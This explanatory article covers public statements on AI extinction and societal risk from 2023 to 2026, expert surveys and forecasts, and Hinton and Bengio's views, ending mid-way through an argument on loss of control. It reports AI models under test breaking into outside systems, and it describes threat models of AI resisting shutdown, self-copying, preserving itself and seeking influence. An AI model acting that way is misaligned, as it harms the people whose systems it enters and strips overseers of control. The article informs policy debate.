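# The open letters on AI extinction and societal risk, and the dispute over prohibition

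## The statements and what they ask for

Since March 2023, AI researchers, company executives, politicians and campaigners have signed a series of public statements about the dangers of AI. Some signatories fear that AI could cause human extinction, while others worry more about jobs, surveillance, elections or cyberattacks. They usually oppose unchecked development, which means building more capable AI without binding limits that someone outside the companies sets and enforces. In several of the statements, they demand a legal ban on certain kinds of AI. Critics dispute both the size of the risk and the idea that a ban would reduce it.

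An open letter of this kind is a short text that one organisation or a small group drafts and many other people and organisations then sign. Signatories have to accept the whole text, so every added clause loses signatures, and a single sentence can gather people who agree on little else. The clearest case is the *Statement on AI Risk*, one sentence about extinction that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published in May 2023. It gives no probability, date, policy or account of how AI would kill anyone. The head of a company that builds AI and a professor who wanted the company to stop could both sign it without conceding anything to each other. This limits what the signatures show, because two people who both call a problem a priority may favour opposite remedies.

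Yoshua Bengio signed at least six of the seven main statements, and Geoffrey Hinton signed at least four. Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and a Nobel laureate in physics, did much of the early work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Bengio and Yann LeCun. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and founded Mila, Quebec's AI institute. He also chairs an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI and directs research at LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI designs.

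### Terms

Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Societal-scale risk is the chance of harm large enough to disrupt whole societies, including harm that no one expects to cause extinction. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so which systems count changes every few months. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A ban on frontier AI would affect products that people use today, whereas a ban on superintelligence would forbid something that does not yet exist.

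People often call every demand in these letters a ban, although the demands differ a good deal.

- A pause is a halt for a limited time, voluntary or imposed. In March 2023 the signatories asked laboratories to stop training larger models for six months.
- A prohibition, or ban, is a law against developing a class of AI systems. One principle in the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 rules out AI that can copy itself or resist shutdown, and the drafters attached no condition on which the rule would end.
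- A moratorium is a prohibition that ends when stated conditions are met, like the halt to frontier AI that civil society groups demanded in September 2026.
- A red line forbids one specific use or behaviour while other development continues. The stock example is a rule against letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons.

The statements do not keep to this usage. The 2023 letter uses "moratorium" to mean a pause that governments impose. The October 2025 statement calls for a "prohibition" but sets conditions for lifting it, which makes it a moratorium.

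### The two statements of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, co-founded by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, formerly of Skype, organised the first of the big letters (Fortune, 2023). The letter is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, and had just over 1,100 signatories when Fortune reported on it on 29 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to cover every key actor, and for governments to step in if the companies did not agree quickly.

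During the six months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, strict enough to make a compliant system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also called for policymakers to set up new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to separate real from synthetic content, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not stop AI research in general or the use of systems already on the market.

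The letter presents the dangers as four questions: whether we should let machines fill our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation. Its answer is that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Bengio signed it. Bengio's institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. By August 2026 the letter had 31,810 signatures.

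Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement. The signatories declare that reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction "should be a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and they name pandemics and nuclear war as examples. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) remarked that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. In the preamble, the drafters gave two reasons for keeping the statement short. They said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text might open the discussion. They also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously, meaning that each worried expert would know about the others and know that the others knew.

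The extinction statement succeeded in attracting signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors from Chinese universities and scholars of pandemics, climate and nuclear technology also signed, but no leader of Meta did.

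The release also shows how easily a publicist can overstate such a text. Its headline puts the risk of extinction from AI "on scale with nuclear war", but the signatories had only put the two on one list of priorities. That is a weaker claim, because a government can treat two dangers as priorities without thinking them equally likely or equally bad. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, also used the release to call for global action and for institutions to guard against AI risks, neither of which was in the sentence people had signed.

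### Red lines and superintelligence, 2025

Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the next major text, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley ran the campaign. The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". They named harms including engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and systematic violations of human rights. They also said that many experts expect meaningful human control to become harder to exert in the coming years.

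The organisers sort possible red lines into limits on how people use AI and limits on how AI systems behave. The uses they list include nuclear command, mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that passes itself off as human. The behaviours include the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could attack critical infrastructure. But the organisers endorse none of these limits and leave the choice to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Signatories have therefore agreed that governments should draw red lines, but not on any specific one. That openness probably helped to attract signatories as different as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister. In the launch release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the organisers counted more than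 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations. By July 2026 they counted more than 300 individuals and more than 90 organisations.

A month after the red lines launch, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which governments should not lift until there is a broad consensus among scientists that the work will be safe and controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in". A paragraph of context above the statement lists the worries behind it: economic obsolescence; loss of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control; threats to national security; and finally "even potential human extinction", the only AI harm named in the one-sentence statement of May 2023.

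The statement launched on 22 October 2025, but the institute's own pages give conflicting dates. The press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, is dated 27 March 2026, and the institute's list of open letters gives 22 September 2025. *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 newsletter, gives the 22 October date and reproduces a post from launch day.

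The definition of superintelligence also varies. The statement's own page defines it as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin wrote "most cognitive tasks" in the press release. The difference hardly matters in a campaign, but it would matter in a statute, because only the press release's wording would forbid a system that was better than every human at most cognitive tasks but failed at many others.

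Supporters also disagree on what to call the demand. The Center for AI Safety described it as a moratorium. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, said in the release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. His reading is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition", but it fits the two conditions, since a company that satisfied the scientists and the public could go ahead.

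The signatories were more politically diverse than before. They included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, as well as Prince Harry, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Hinton and Bengio. The total number of signatures is less clear, but "more than 71,000" is a safe figure. The institute reported almost 65,000 at the end of October 2025. The statement's page showed 71,390 in July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, but the institute's list of open letters showed 134,015 in August. Since the total had grown by only a few thousand in the nine months to July, the near doubling within weeks seems more likely to reflect a different way of counting than new signatures.

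### The statements of 2026

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration (2026)*, which the Future of Life Institute announced on 4 March 2026, sets out 33 principles under five headings. One principle repeats the superintelligence prohibition with both its conditions. The others deal with off-switches, monopolies, children's attachment to chatbots, privacy, legal personhood for AI (which the declaration rejects) and criminal penalties for executives. The preamble objects to a "race to replace" people, first as creators and companions and then in most jobs and decisions, as a threat to civil liberties and democratic governance.

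Endorsements now came from beyond computer science, including from the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. But the declaration's 33 principles made it harder to support without reservations. The Project Liberty Institute signed with a note that some provisions on liability and on competition "will need elaboration" before they could become policy.

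Employees of the AI companies published their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. They warned that some companies may be close to automating AI research entirely. AI would then improve AI, and progress could accelerate (an intelligence explosion) beyond people's ability to oversee it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace" such development. Pacing here means a deliberate slowdown by the companies, without a ban, and the employees asked only for the means to carry it out. The letter had more than 1,200 signatures the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and later passed 1,300. The Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* lists Dario Amodei and the DeepMind co-founder Shane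 Legg among the signatories. That summer, more than 200 participants in an assembly of Nobel laureates also adopted a declaration, "Humanity at the Threshold", which called for a ban on AI in nuclear decisions and for work towards a coordinated slowdown.

On 29 September 2026, a group of civil society organisations called the developers' new willingness to slow down "a significant admission" and demanded far more than the developers had. The signatories want governments to impose an immediate global moratorium on developing, financing and selling frontier AI, companies to stop at once, and investors to withhold money. The halt would last until five conditions are met, beginning with independent certification of advanced models. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group, published the full text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026); IFEX is an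 international network of such groups.

These groups define frontier AI as "advanced or autonomous" models with the potential to cause severe or widespread harm, so the halt could cover even a model well behind the leading ones. They give the existential threat one sentence and attribute it to experts. The harms they say they have documented themselves are present ones, including surveillance, misinformation, the loss of entry-level jobs and the concentration of wealth and power.

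Two weeks later, on 13 October 2026, a group of scientists published a much narrower letter, after AI models under test had broken into outside companies' systems. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told BetaKit that the drafters had first talked with people in both AI and computer security (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). The scientists predicted that without immediate changes "future incidents will be far more damaging to our exposed critical infrastructure" (BNN Bloomberg, *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come, scientists warn*, 2026). In the short term, they want developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks in sealed test environments with no internet connection.

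For the longer term, they propose an international body that would set containment standards and keep a registry of failures. Developers would report each failure to that body, which would eventually make it public. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the signatories came from 34 countries and considered industry's voluntary commitments insufficient. *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo*, a report by the Spanish news agency EFE published by CNN Chile, put the number of signatories at 420. They include Hinton, Bengio and Russell, but not LeCun.

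### How the demands and the harms changed

The table sets the seven main statements side by side and adds the employees' letter.

| Date | Statement and organiser | Harm named | Demand | Notable signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter, Future of Life Institute | Propaganda, loss of jobs, replacement by nonhuman minds, loss of control | Six-month pause in training systems beyond GPT-4; governments to impose it if companies refuse | Bengio, Musk, Wozniak |
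| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement, Center for AI Safety | Extinction | "Global priority"; no policy | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |
| 22 September 2025 | Red lines call, French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, Center for Human-Compatible AI | Pandemics, disinformation, manipulation, unemployment, human rights violations, loss of control | International agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Hinton, Bengio, Ressa, Pachocki |
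| 22 October 2025 | Superintelligence statement, Future of Life Institute | Economic obsolescence, loss of liberty and control, security risks, extinction | Prohibition on superintelligence, with two conditions for lifting it | Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, Rice, Mullen |
| 4 March 2026 | Pro-Human declaration, a coalition including the Future of Life Institute | Replacement of people, concentration of power, harm to children, liberty and self-government | 33 principles, among them the superintelligence prohibition and liability for companies | Bengio, Bannon, Rice, American Federation of Teachers |
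| 28 July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies | Automated AI research that outruns human oversight | US support for tools to slow development | Amodei, Legg |
| 29 September 2026 | Moratorium statement, civil society organisations | Fraud, surveillance, weapons, misinformation, loss of jobs, concentration of power, existential threat | Immediate global moratorium on frontier AI | Media Rights Agenda and other IFEX members |
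| 13 October 2026 | Containment letter, scientists in AI and computer security | Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Sealed test environments, an international standards body, a registry of failures | Hinton, Bengio, Russell |

The demands grew stronger after May 2023, when the extinction statement asked the world for attention. In September 2025 a statement called for an enforceable agreement on particular uses and behaviours, and a month later another called for a prohibition on a whole class of future systems. A year after that, civil society groups wanted to stop the sale of systems already in use. The first statement mentioned only extinction, and later ones added threats to jobs, liberty and self-government.

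The pause letter only partly fits this account. It came first, in March 2023, yet it already raised concerns about propaganda, job losses and democracy. On harms, the statement of May 2023 therefore looks like the exception, and the later texts took up concerns it had left out. The move towards binding limits holds up better. The pause letter asked companies to pause for six months, and governments to act only if the companies would not. The prohibition proposed in October 2025 has no fixed end, and only a government could impose it.

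In the latest letter, from October 2026, the scientists follow one trend by calling for outside oversight, having lost patience with voluntary promises. They depart from the other by naming a single kind of harm and asking for containment, where others had asked for a halt. The difference probably depends largely on who drafts each statement. Specialists in computer security write about sandboxes, while a teachers' union or a press-freedom group has other reasons to sign. An endorser of the Pro-Human declaration may have signed because of what chatbots do to children, and may never have thought about extinction.

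## What the signatures show about expert opinion

Many people who study AI have signed the warnings, but the lists of names don't show what share of experts agree, because organisers don't count those who read the text and declined to sign. Without that share, the signatures are not enough to establish that the warnings are probably right, even if people who study AI are more likely than others to be right about its dangers.

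The number of signatures on a letter does not show what share of experts agree with it. For a 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found email addresses for 20,066 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in a single year. If only one in twenty of them feared extinction, an organiser could still collect about a thousand expert signatures. The containment letter of October 2026 had 420, which could come from a field that agrees almost unanimously or from a small minority.

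A list of signatures can still refute the claim that no serious scientist holds a given view. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, both signed the extinction statement of May 2023, and the Center for AI Safety checked signatures by email or personal contact. But opponents can draw up lists too, and comparing the lengths of the lists can't settle who is right. In July 2023 BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, published a letter saying that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity". It had more than 1,370 signatories, according to *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’* (Taylor, 2023).

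Signatories also select themselves, and a survey at Harvard suggests that this effect can be large. The organisers of a public event on AI risk asked their audience almost the same extinction question that Grace and colleagues had put to researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60% before the event, compared with 5% among the researchers. Some of the gap has other causes, since the audience was a different population, saw a slightly different question and answered more than two years later. Still, people who attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried already, as are people who sign a letter about it.

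A signatory's fame can also mislead, because expertise in one field does not carry over to another. Martin Hellman, who signed in May 2023, won his Turing Award for cryptography. Even AI scientists have special knowledge of only part of what the statements raise. Whether AI systems could escape control is partly a technical question, but estimating how likely that is requires forecasting, and whether a ban would work depends largely on politics. CFR, the American foreign-policy think tank, asked 350 foreign-policy experts what they expected AI governance to look like by 2035. More than 80% expected it to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic institutions would keep up with AI. These forecasts suggest that a worldwide prohibition would be hard to enforce, and few computer scientists have the expertise to dispute them.

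### Why people signed

For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) of MIT asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 of them, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

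The signatories signed mainly to draw attention to their concerns. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to slow down in a race that no company could safely leave on its own. Others hoped to reach regulators or the public. Their worries included misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power. Everyone who replied agreed that companies were developing AI too fast.

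The sample is small, and people who answer such an email may differ from those who ignore it. But the finding is hard to dismiss, because these experts' early signatures gave the letter its credibility. A signature on the pause letter is good evidence that the signatory wanted more caution, but weak evidence that they believed in extinction risk or even supported a pause.

The extinction statement is a single sentence, so people could not sign it while disagreeing with most of its lines, as they could with a longer letter. Its weakness is that people with very different estimates of the chance of catastrophe can sign it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) records published estimates ranging from 0%, by Yann LeCun, to nearly 100%, by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI cannot be controlled.

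Even numerical estimates can obscure disagreement among experts. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects estimates that AI researchers gave in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no time limit given in the interview Klainerman cites. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments did not regulate and companies did not slow down together. Averaging these three figures would be meaningless because they differ in their time limits and conditions.

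### What surveys of researchers found

Unlike a list of signatures, a survey has a known population and a count of those who did not reply. Grace and colleagues ran theirs in October 2023. They invited everyone whose address they had found, offered $50 for taking part, and described the topic only vaguely so that worried people would not be especially likely to respond. They received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses. With that response rate the results could be biased, but they looked for signs of bias and found none large enough to change the results much.

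They put the extinction question in three versions, each to a different random group.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

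The first two rows are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second outcome cannot be more probable than the first, yet its median is twice as high. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so the inconsistency is between groups, not within any one person's answers. It probably arose because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on how they were asked about existential risk from AI.

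The means are two or three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%. The median, the answer in the middle, is 5%. The mean is 16%, which is higher than four of the five answers. Campaigners who quote the mean and sceptics who quote the median can therefore both be accurate. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, while the mean takes full account of how high the minority's answers were. All three questions also cover permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, so neither figure is an estimate of extinction alone.

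Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave the outcome a chance of at least 10%. So the signatories are not a fringe, although the typical researcher is much less worried than the best-known of them. The Center for AI Safety said that the breadth of signatories to the October 2025 superintelligence statement "demonstrates that opinions are changing", but a new list cannot show that, because the text and the people invited have also changed. Detecting a change of opinion requires putting the same question to similar people twice. Grace and colleagues did so in 2022 and 2023, before and after the pause letter and the extinction statement, and neither median changed.

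Opinion on the speed of AI progress may have shifted since 2023. That year, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The two questions differ too much to measure the shift, but the gap between the results is wide enough that some of the shift is probably real.

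In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation reported asking more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question about what worried them most about AI. Existential threat was not the main answer. This is compatible with the 2023 results, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may well worry more about harms that seem nearly certain. Another report on researchers' attitudes, quoted in Tech Brew (2025), described the range of views as "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

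### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out why some AI experts worry about existential risk more than others. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. Two clusters of belief stood out. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always turn off a system that behaved badly. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

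The least worried respondents also knew the least about the theory behind such worries. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that better explanations of such concepts would help. But worry could instead lead to knowledge, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from an AI safety fellowship programme with which Field was affiliated. The safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning.

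Respondents agreed more than the two clusters suggest. About 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. Some must have held both views. They would readily sign the one-sentence statement of May 2023 but might well refuse to sign a call for a ban.

### What forecasters expect

AI researchers have no special training in prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and a sample of the public. Its newest results on catastrophe, from a survey in May and June 2026, appear in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute asked how likely it was that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of all people died within five years. The experts answered for a slow scenario,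 in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The panel's 10% does not necessarily show agreement with the more worried researchers of 2023, because the questions covered different outcomes. The panel's question included a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which falls far short of extinction, so these experts must think extinction less likely than the table's figures. The 2023 questions included a future in which everyone lives but has permanently lost power, which the panel's question did not.

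The figures also depend on how likely rapid progress is. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked forecasters what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best description of events, but an early report on the panel presented their answers as the probability of each scenario. Institute staff corrected the wording after readers objected.

The panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The experts predicted how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, and their median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The same panel thinks catastrophe is several times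 more likely if progress is rapid, so underestimating the pace would make its overall estimate of the risk too low.

### Who did not sign

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement in May 2023 but not the call for a prohibition in October 2025. They may have been just as worried by then. The first text required nothing of them, whereas the prohibition would have outlawed what their companies were trying to build. Amodei later signed the employees' letter of July 2026, which called only for the means to slow down. The chief executives' decisions to sign seem to depend more on what a text calls for than on how dangerous they think AI is.

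LeCun and Meta's leaders never signed the statement. LeCun's reasons are largely technical, and he has defended them for years. The other Meta leaders' reasons are harder to infer, because an executive who thinks the risk is imaginary and one who merely dislikes regulation would both have declined to sign.

Other people did not sign because they objected to the proposed remedy. According to the Center for AI Safety, the policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the superintelligence statement did not explain how a moratorium would work, and that one would be difficult to carry out. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that statements of consensus can motivate people to work out such details. Many AI ethics researchers rejected the 2023 letters because, in their view, the drafters had neglected the harm AI was already doing. A person who did not sign may therefore think AI is harmless, think a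 ban is unworkable, or be angrier about AI than the signatories are.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Many critics attribute the signatures to self-interest. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts that opponents of the 2023 letters accused prominent signatories of trying to "moat out" their competitors, meaning that they wanted rules that would keep rivals out of the market. Joanna Bryson, who works on AI ethics, called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". Others pointed out that some signatories ran AI companies and could have stopped developing the technology themselves. In September, Lennard (2026) renewed the charge in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, arguing that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich.

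Some of the evidence fits doubts about the industry signatories' sincerity. Elon Musk signed a letter in March 2023 asking others to pause, and by July he had launched his own AI company, xAI. The chief executives signed a one-sentence statement that proposed no policy, but did not sign the statement that would have bound them. In September 2026 several of them began calling for a slowdown, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* noted that China had called the idea a "Cold War tactic". A slowdown that binds every company would also protect whoever is ahead, so the executives' support for one does not show whether they are sincere.

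But the charge explains only the signatures of people who stand to gain. If we remove every company executive and employee from the May 2023 statement, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Hellman remain, along with professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology. The superintelligence statement asks for a ban on the most valuable version of AI, which someone who wanted to sell AI would be unlikely to ask for, and very few of its prominent signatories are company executives or employees.

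The charge also fits badly with what some insiders have done. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" and added that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, then warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

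People inside the companies may be sincere and still be biased. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were. Company staff may see more of what the newest systems can do, or they may overrate what they spend their days building.

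A signatory without a commercial stake may have other interests, such as grants and reputation. Bengio directs a non-profit whose work would matter much less if the risk were small. Sceptics also have interests. Meta gains if governments see nothing to regulate, and BCS, a professional body, used its reassuring letter to argue that licensed professionals should build AI. Readers can reasonably give the executives' signatures little weight as evidence, but a critic who wants to dismiss the other signatories has to show that their argument is wrong.

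### What the public wants

Opinion polls measure whether the public consents to the risks of AI, but they cannot establish how dangerous AI is, just as they could not establish whether a drug is safe. The public has a say in which risks a government may accept on its behalf, and the superintelligence statement makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting the prohibition.

In an October 2026 poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a poll that the Center for AI Safety cited in May 2023, 61% saw AI as a danger to humanity, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI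 could destroy humanity* (2026) reported another majority in September 2026.

The experts, however, expected both more accidents and more benefits from AI than the public did. In the forecasting panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, while the median member of the public gave 35%. 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

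Polls commissioned by campaigners should be read with some care. The Future of Life Institute released one with the superintelligence statement, in which 64% of respondents did not want superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Hardin quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as claiming from the second figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support that, because the 95% includes everyone who did not endorse the status quo, including people with no opinion.

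Support for slowing AI development also doesn't prove support for a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Later that month, civil society groups demanded a complete halt to frontier AI.

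## Why Hinton and Bengio fear losing control of AI

For most of their careers, Hinton and Bengio worked to make neural networks more capable and worried little about where that would lead. They now fear loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against human interests. Extinction is the worst outcome they foresee, but people could also survive a loss of control and live in a world where machines made all the important decisions.

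### How they changed their minds

Hinton resigned from Google in 2023, after more than a decade there, to talk freely about the risks of AI. In November 2026, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said that he and his peers had always assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’* that he now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

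In 2023 Hinton put the chance of catastrophic consequences for humanity at about 10%, and a year later he raised it. On 9 September 2026 he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that 10% seemed a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. He added that nobody knows how to make a proper estimate, but that 1% would be silly. He was largely agreeing with Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, who put the chance above 10% within ten years. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reported, in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), that Hinton once thought a catastrophe might be 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now ten years or less.

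The change in timing matters more than the percentage. A 10% risk spread evenly over 40 years is about 0.26% a year, while the same risk over ten years is about 1% a year, four times as much. But Hinton's figures are too rough for much calculation. By mid-October he was putting the risk at 10% to 20% over the next few decades, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026).

Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's number wasn't based on science or research. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything, only conveying that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car if told it had a 10% chance of overturning. That comparison is a good argument for refusing a 10% risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is 10%. Hinton has also made a testable forecast. Booth (2026), in *it might turn out we were better off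 without AI*, reported on 3 November that Hinton expected AI might cause a large incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems.

Bengio has described his change of mind as a confession. For years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. Bengio (2026) wrote in *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* that he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning", telling himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would fix them in time. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he realised that the field was much closer than he had assumed to building capable systems that nobody knew how to control. He signed the pause letter four months later. His account shows how motivated reasoning can make a leading expert dismiss a danger, but it does not establish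 that his current reasoning is sound.

In September 2026 Bengio told the news agency AFP in an interview that humanity is "losing control" of AI (The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026)). At a meeting at UN headquarters that month, he said that if AI keeps improving and nobody solves alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, he thinks it "almost certain" that some systems will be smart enough to get past our defences (ChinaTechNews' *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026)). This estimate is conditional, so it is not comparable with Hinton's 10%. Someone who expects researchers to solve alignment could agree with it and still think extinction very unlikely.

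### From a goal to a loss of control

Hinton's argument starts with an ordinary task and needs no malice on anyone's part. It goes roughly like this:

1. People give a capable AI system a goal and leave it to work out the means.
2. The system forms subgoals, meaning intermediate aims that help it to reach the goal.
3. Some subgoals help with almost any goal. A system that is switched off achieves nothing, and a system with more influence usually achieves more.
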